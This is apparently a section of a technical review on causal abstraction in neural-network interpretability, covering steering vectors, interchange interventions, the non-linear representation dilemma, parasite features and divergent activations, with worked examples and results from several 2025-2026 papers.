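| Ablation with noise | Adds random numbers to activations | Interventional | The result depends on the old activations |
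| Concept erasure | Removes the component along one or more directions | Interventional | Everything else in the activations stays |
| Steering | Adds a fixed vector | Interventional | The result depends on the old activations |
| Installing new weights | Gives a unit a new function of its inputs | Soft | The new function does not refer to the old one |
| Adjusting existing weights | For example, doubles them | Interventional | The new function depends on the old weights |

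Under the definitions, whether editing a network's weights is a hard intervention depends on what the causal model contains. If the weights are variables in the model, setting them to new values is a hard intervention.

Researchers use these names less consistently than the table suggests. According to Geiger and colleagues, some use "activation patching" only for interchange interventions, while others also use it for ablation or arbitrary changes to activations. Readers have to check which intervention an experiment used before comparing its results with those of other experiments.

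The operations also differ in what they can show. Geiger and colleagues represent an ablation experiment with a high-level model that has an input, an output and a switch that turns a concept off. Such an experiment can show that the network needs the concept for some behaviour, but not how the network uses it, because the high-level model has no variable for the concept's value.

### How steering departs from a hard intervention

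Steering adds a vector v to the activations h at some layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a common way to find v. One averages the activations for two contrasting behaviours, such as refusing a request and complying with it, and takes the difference.

Steering looks similar to setting a variable called "refusal" to True, but it moves the activations by a fixed amount from wherever they were. Suppose the coordinate along v is −1 for one input and 3 for another, with an average of 1:

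| Operation | Coordinate for each input | After a second application |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 and 3 | −1 and 3 |
| Steering: add 4 | 3 and 7 | 7 and 11 |
| Fixing: set to 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Erasure: set to the average | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Fixing and erasure behave like hard interventions on the rotated coordinate. Steering adds a constant, so repeated steering accumulates, and the difference between the two inputs stays the same. The network may also never produce the value 7 by itself. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steers a model from one language to another and tries strengths of up to 30 times the average difference between the two languages.

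A successful interchange analysis implies that one can control the network, but Geiger and colleagues point out that being able to control a network does not imply that an interchange analysis will succeed. Suppose a unit C is 0 for every input, X ranges from 0 to 5, and the output is "yes" if X + C is greater than 5. Adding 10 to C always produces "yes", so C can be used to control the output. An interchange intervention replaces C's value with its value on another input, which is also 0, so the output never changes. C plays no part in how the network distinguishes its inputs.

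One can still describe steering as causal abstraction by letting ω map the addition of the steering vector v to a high-level intervention. Geiger and colleagues accept that this explains how to control the network, but they say an analysis will not show how the network reasons unless ω covers interchange interventions.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise treats a steering vector as a way to influence behaviour. Claiming that the network represents honesty or refusal as a variable requires further evidence that the vector works on other kinds of input and that its effect is specific. Ideally, interventions on the vector should also combine with the network's other computations as the high-level model predicts.

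### Edits that later computation uses

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested the last of these requirements. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text.

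If the edit changes the state, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When the next move changed, the next state usually changed with it, so the edit had not just inserted a fixed answer. For a second model, the figures were 93% and 94%.

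Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering works in the same way. They used function vectors, a form of steering that extracts a task from examples. For example, a prompt with ten English words and their Spanish translations leads the model to translate the next word. Shuffling the translations among the words removes the task from the prompt, and adding the function vector can restore it.

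They studied one task in each of two models, with 64 new prompts per model. The reference was the improvement from replacing the last token's activations, at the chosen layer and every later one, with those from the correct prompt. This always produced the correct answer. The table gives other interventions' effects as shares of that improvement in the correct answer's score:

| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
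|---|---|---|
| Replace the activations once | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At their usual strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical distance between the activations for the shuffled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore did not work by recreating the model's normal activations for the task. Inserting those activations at the same place had almost no effect.

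The function vector's direction mattered in Llama, where other vectors of the same size had little effect or made the correct answer less likely. In Qwen, three other structured vectors worked at least as well as the function vector, with effects of 61% to 67%, and a random vector had an effect of 18%. Without such controls, researchers could attribute to one direction an effect that many large vectors produce.

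The results cover only one task and, for each model, one layer, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. Replacing the last token's activations at a single layer may also fail because the model stores the task elsewhere, such as in the activations of the examples, whose answers are still shuffled. So the experiment does not show that these models lack an internal variable for the task.

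## When a neural network passes the test for the wrong reason

An algorithm can match a neural network on almost every swap and still misdescribe how the network works. A search chooses the axes for the swaps to increase agreement with the algorithm, so the agreement may come mostly from the search rather than from the network's own computation.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, but the definition of abstraction does not require them. Any one-to-one map will do, including maps that bend the space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if researchers allow all such maps, every algorithm for a task passes the swap test perfectly on every network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

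| Assumption | When it holds |
|---|---|
| One can list the possible inputs | True of texts and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding |
| In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer | Can fail for very large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has a unit for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order, and a spare unit in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
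| The network solves the task | Easy to check |

The proof turns the map into a lookup table. Suppose there are four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and a layer with two units. We can choose new coordinates that both equal the input's number, so input 3 gets the code (3, 3). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable. It identifies the input, so it also determines the variable's value.

Copying the first coordinate from input 1 into a run on input 3 gives the code (1, 3), which no input produces. The map has to convert this code back into an activation, but nothing determines which one. If the algorithm predicts True for this swap, we can pick an activation that the rest of the network turns into True. The four inputs give 12 mixed codes, so we can make every swap agree with the algorithm by making 12 such choices.

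The full proof does this layer by layer. There are always unused activations to pick, because each answer has uncountably many and there are only countably many possible swaps. The map then contains all the algorithm's predictions, and the network contributes only the final conversion of activations into answers.

### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. The experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore compare rotations with a more flexible map, a neural network in which every step can be reversed.

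On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer of a small network than in the earlier layers. This would normally suggest that the two comparisons are easiest to find in the earlier layers. But with the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. Zaghw and colleagues point out that exact agreement between two models does not show where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. On an untrained copy of the network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% IIA.

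The language experiments used Pythia, a family of open models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the flexible map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, and less accurately with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters.

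A model that cannot do the task can score well because the map supplies the answers. Swapping an input with itself would expose this, since the activations stay the same and the model gives its usual wrong answer. When the swap is between different inputs, the map can change the activations so that the model gives the right answer.

In practice, a map can memorise only a limited amount. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first object into its intermediate variable, and its IIA stayed near 50% under every kind of map. The flexible map exceeded 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but could not exceed 55% when there were 1.28 million.

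### What would justify a linear map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation of 16 units has 120 adjustable angles and applies the same transformation to every input, so it cannot store a separate answer for each pair of inputs. But a network may store a variable in a way that no linear map can isolate, and a linear search would miss it. Restricting the search to linear maps needs a justification other than the scores it produces.

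A network's next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can read a linear coordinate in one step. This makes linear storage convenient but doesn't prove that a given network uses it. In the Pythia experiments, as the largest model learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. The researchers found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly.

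Neuroscientists face the same choice when they fit linear maps from brain recordings to the features of a computational model. According to Geiger and colleagues in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, some consider these maps too permissive and others too restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations, but in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represented non-linearly. This is weak evidence that none exist, because most searches have used linear maps.

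One way to check whether a map is too flexible is to repeat the whole analysis, including the search, on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score stays high, it is weak evidence of what the trained network learned. Testing on new content, rather than only on new pairs of familiar inputs, also helps. When the Pythia experiment used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy was low on the new names.

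### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a swap can connect two directions in a network's activations that the network does not connect. The activations differ along the first direction according to some property of the input, and moving them along the second changes the output. A swap along an axis between the two reads the property from the first direction and changes the output through the second. They call the resulting variable a parasite feature.

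A made-up network shows how this can give a perfect score. The network adds two-digit numbers correctly, using units that we leave alone. It also has two other coordinates:

- C is 3 if the units digits produce a carry and −3 if they do not. Later layers ignore it.
- S is 0 for every input. Later layers would add 10 to the answer if S rose above 1 and subtract 10 if it fell below −1.

The proposed algorithm has a variable for the carry. Replacing a carry with no carry should therefore lower the answer by 10.

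| Run | C, S | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 27 + 64 | 3, 0 | 91 |
| Source, 18 + 11 | −3, 0 | 29 |
| Base with C from the source | −3, 0 | 91 |
| Base with the diagonal coordinate (C + S)/√2 from the source | 0, −3 | 81 |

Swapping C alone has no effect, but swapping the diagonal coordinate gives the output the algorithm predicts. The swap in the other direction changes 29 to 39, and swaps between inputs with the same carry change nothing. IIA is 100%, even though the network uses neither coordinate to add.

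A rotation has to read and write along the same axis. A general linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

h′ = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w,

where the brackets measure the difference between the source's and the base's activations along r. The map can thus pick up a faint signal about the input and write a large change to the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, compared with the spread within each group and the push needed along the second. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. (Both theorems also need the unedited network to agree with the algorithm, which the printed conditions leave out. Otherwise, swapping an input with itself would give the wrong answer.)

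### Finding parasites in language models

To find parasites in real models, Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear stretch within a single plane, a map only slightly more flexible than the rotations in common use. They first tried to fit this map to rules that no competent language model should follow. For example, a subject's gender does not affect whether an English verb is singular or plural, but they trained the map so that swapping a masculine subject's activations with a feminine subject's would change "is" to "are".

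| Rule imposed by the swap | Model | Result with rotation and stretch | Result with rotation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's gender sets the verb's number | Qwen2-1.5b | target verb form about 17 times likelier relative to the other | about 8 times |
| Subject's gender sets the verb's number | GPT2-medium | about 12 times | about 13 times |
| Food or entertainment as the topic sets the sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | target label about 37 times likelier relative to the other | – |
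| A carry changes the sum by n, for n from 1 to 9 | Llama-3.1-8B | at least 96.6% of swaps succeed | – |

The figures for gender come from the best layer for each map. In GPT2-medium, rotations imposed the false rule as strongly as the more flexible map did, which is a reason not to rely on rotations. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations found parasites in that model.

The sentiment experiment also shows that testing on new content is not always enough. The training and test sentences used different nouns and adjectives, but the false rule still carried over to the test sentences. In the Pythia experiment, holding out names exposed the flexible map because that map had fitted particular inputs. A parasite instead relies on directions that separate whole categories, so it works for new members of those categories.

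False rules about gender are unlikely to fool anyone, but the carry in addition is a more troubling case because a real adding algorithm could plausibly use a carry variable. Llama-3.1-8B answers 99.1% of two-digit sums correctly, yet in an earlier benchmark a carry variable had not been found using rotations. With the added stretch, swaps changed the answer by 10, as a carry should. But the same method could also make a carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, so its success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama uses the variable.

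**Checks for parasites.** The experiments suggest three:

1. Train the same kind of map to implement a rule that the network should not follow, such as adding 7 for each carry. If this works about as well as the real hypothesis, the score does not support the hypothesis.
2. Remove the learned axes and see whether the network can still do the task. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two axes they had found for the carry, Llama's accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of axes left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13.
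3. Move inputs to many points in the plane of the learned axes and record the answers. For a genuine variable, inputs should already lie in the region that produces their own answers. For the carry, all the original inputs lay in a region where the answer did not change, with the regions for +10 and −10 on either side.

Removing axes is not conclusive by itself, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The checks also don't show that Llama has no carry variable. Sutter and colleagues note that Llama could store one non-linearly.

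Researchers disagree about whether this kind of pathway is always a fault. Makelov and co-authors had earlier described a special case, in which one direction has no effect on the output and the other normally stays constant, and regarded the resulting explanations as illusions. Wu and co-authors replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions does not by itself make an explanation wrong. Sutter and co-authors therefore base their objection on whether the two directions are causally unrelated in the network. They define "unrelated" only informally, and their definition is easy to apply to gender and verb number but harder to apply to parts of the same calculation.

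### Activations that no input produces

In the made-up adder, the swap moves S to −3, although S is 0 for every input. Many interventions have this effect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods:

| Method | What it does | Model |
|---|---|---|
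| Mean-difference patching | Adds the difference between two groups' average activations | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Sparse autoencoder | Replaces activations with a reconstruction from learned features, only a few of which are active at once | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Distributed alignment search | Swaps learned coordinates | A Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters |

Grant and colleagues measured divergence mainly by the Earth Mover's Distance. If two sets of activations are piles of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. Their baseline was the distance between the natural activations and the natural examples that each intervention was supposed to imitate. Divergence exceeded this baseline for all three methods. They stress that this does not invalidate the methods or their results.

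Some divergence comes from the shape of the set of natural activations. Suppose this set is a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Swaps always stay within the natural set only if it contains every combination of its coordinates' values. In the earlier rotation by 20 degrees, swaps along the correct axes meet this condition because the inputs include all four combinations of the two bits. Swapping the first unit instead can give (0.940, 0.940), which no input produces. If some combinations never occurred in the inputs, even swaps along the correct axes could produce unnatural activations.

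### When divergence matters

Divergence is harmless if it does not affect the part of the computation that a claim is about. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to the activations does not change the result. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing its value from 2 to 5 does not matter, even if 5 never occurs with the other coordinates' values. But a change that is harmless for a claim about the final answer may not be harmless for a claim about an intermediate layer, because it may alter that layer.

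A small network from Grant and colleagues shows how divergence can produce the expected answer by an abnormal route. It has four activations, h₁ to h₄, and three units in the next layer:

- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The input belongs to class A if the sum of the units is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching is meant to turn a class B activation into a class A one by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

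| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₁ after patching = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B₂ after patching = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches succeed, but the one on B₁ does so only by activating Unit 3, which is 0 for every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who looked only at the final class would credit the network with a mechanism it never uses.

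A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a third class, C, competes with A and B, and a number from the context favours C. After B₁ is patched, the network switches to C once this number exceeds 0.75, whereas on natural inputs it switches only above 1.25. (Grant and colleagues give a threshold of 1, but their weights give 1.25.) Tests that use only numbers below 0.75 would not reveal the problem.

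### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty for divergence, which they call the counterfactual latent loss, to the search. For each swap, they find natural inputs for which the algorithm's variables have the values that the swap should produce. They average the activations for those inputs and penalise swapped activations that are far from the average or point in a different direction.

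In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing IIA. Another version of the penalty applies only to the coordinates being swapped. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this version instead of the usual objective reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised IIA slightly, from 99.7% to 99.9%. The learned axes also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, those with less divergence tended to transfer better, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

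The average of natural activations is not always a safe target. In the small network above, the average of A₁ and A₂ is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 at this point, so the network assigns it to class B. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

**A check for harmful divergence.** For claims about a network's output, they suggest a procedure that anyone with access to the activations can run:

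1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that are closest to the altered activations.
2. Fit a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through these neighbours, and find the point on it closest to the altered activations.
3. Subtract that point from the altered activations to get the divergence, v.
4. Add v to many natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance, treat v as harmless.

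The patched B₁ has neighbours A₁ and A₂, and v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding v to A₁ activates Unit 3 and raises the sum from 0.25 to 0.5, so the check correctly flags the patch. The check can still miss effects that depend on contexts outside the test set. A simpler precaution is to list the units that become active only after the intervention.

The comparison should be with natural activations that have the intended value, not with all natural activations, because a parasite may produce activations that are common for other inputs. In the made-up adder, natural inputs without a carry have C = −3 and S = 0, but the parasitic swap gives C = 0 and S = −3. Penalising this difference would favour swapping C alone, which has no effect on the answer, so the parasite's high score would disappear. This follows from the example, but it would need testing in a language model.

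### Natural states or all states?

Low soft abstraction and soft abstraction differ on the same issue. Low soft abstraction checks only reached states, which can leave mechanisms ambiguous, while soft abstraction checks every state, including artificial ones. Swaps fall in between, because each swapped coordinate comes from a real input but the combination may not match any real input.

One simple rule for the small network assigns an input to class A if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. Another simple rule does so if h₁ or h₂ is at least 1.

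| Activations | Network | Rule using the sum | Rule using either value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ and A₂ | A | A | A |
| B₁ and B₂ | B | B | B |
| B₁ and B₂ after patching | A | A | B |
| Average of A₁ and A₂ | B | A | B |

Both rules predict the network's behaviour perfectly on every natural input, so we cannot use those inputs to choose between them. The patched activations support the sum, while the average supports the other rule. If we require agreement at every state, both rules fail.

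Which states to include depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict answers to ordinary inputs can use either rule, but cannot claim to know which one the network follows. Steering the network requires a rule that holds for the activations that steering produces. Steering vectors can be far longer than the usual distance between activations, as in the experiments by Shih and colleagues, so a rule tested only on natural activations may fail on steered ones.

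Researchers can sometimes avoid the choice by finding a new input that produces the missing combination. Grant and colleagues had to generate new token sequences for the 7-billion-parameter model because its dataset contained few natural examples with the values they needed. If no input can produce the combination, only an artificial state can distinguish the candidate mechanisms, and the network was never trained to behave sensibly in such a state.
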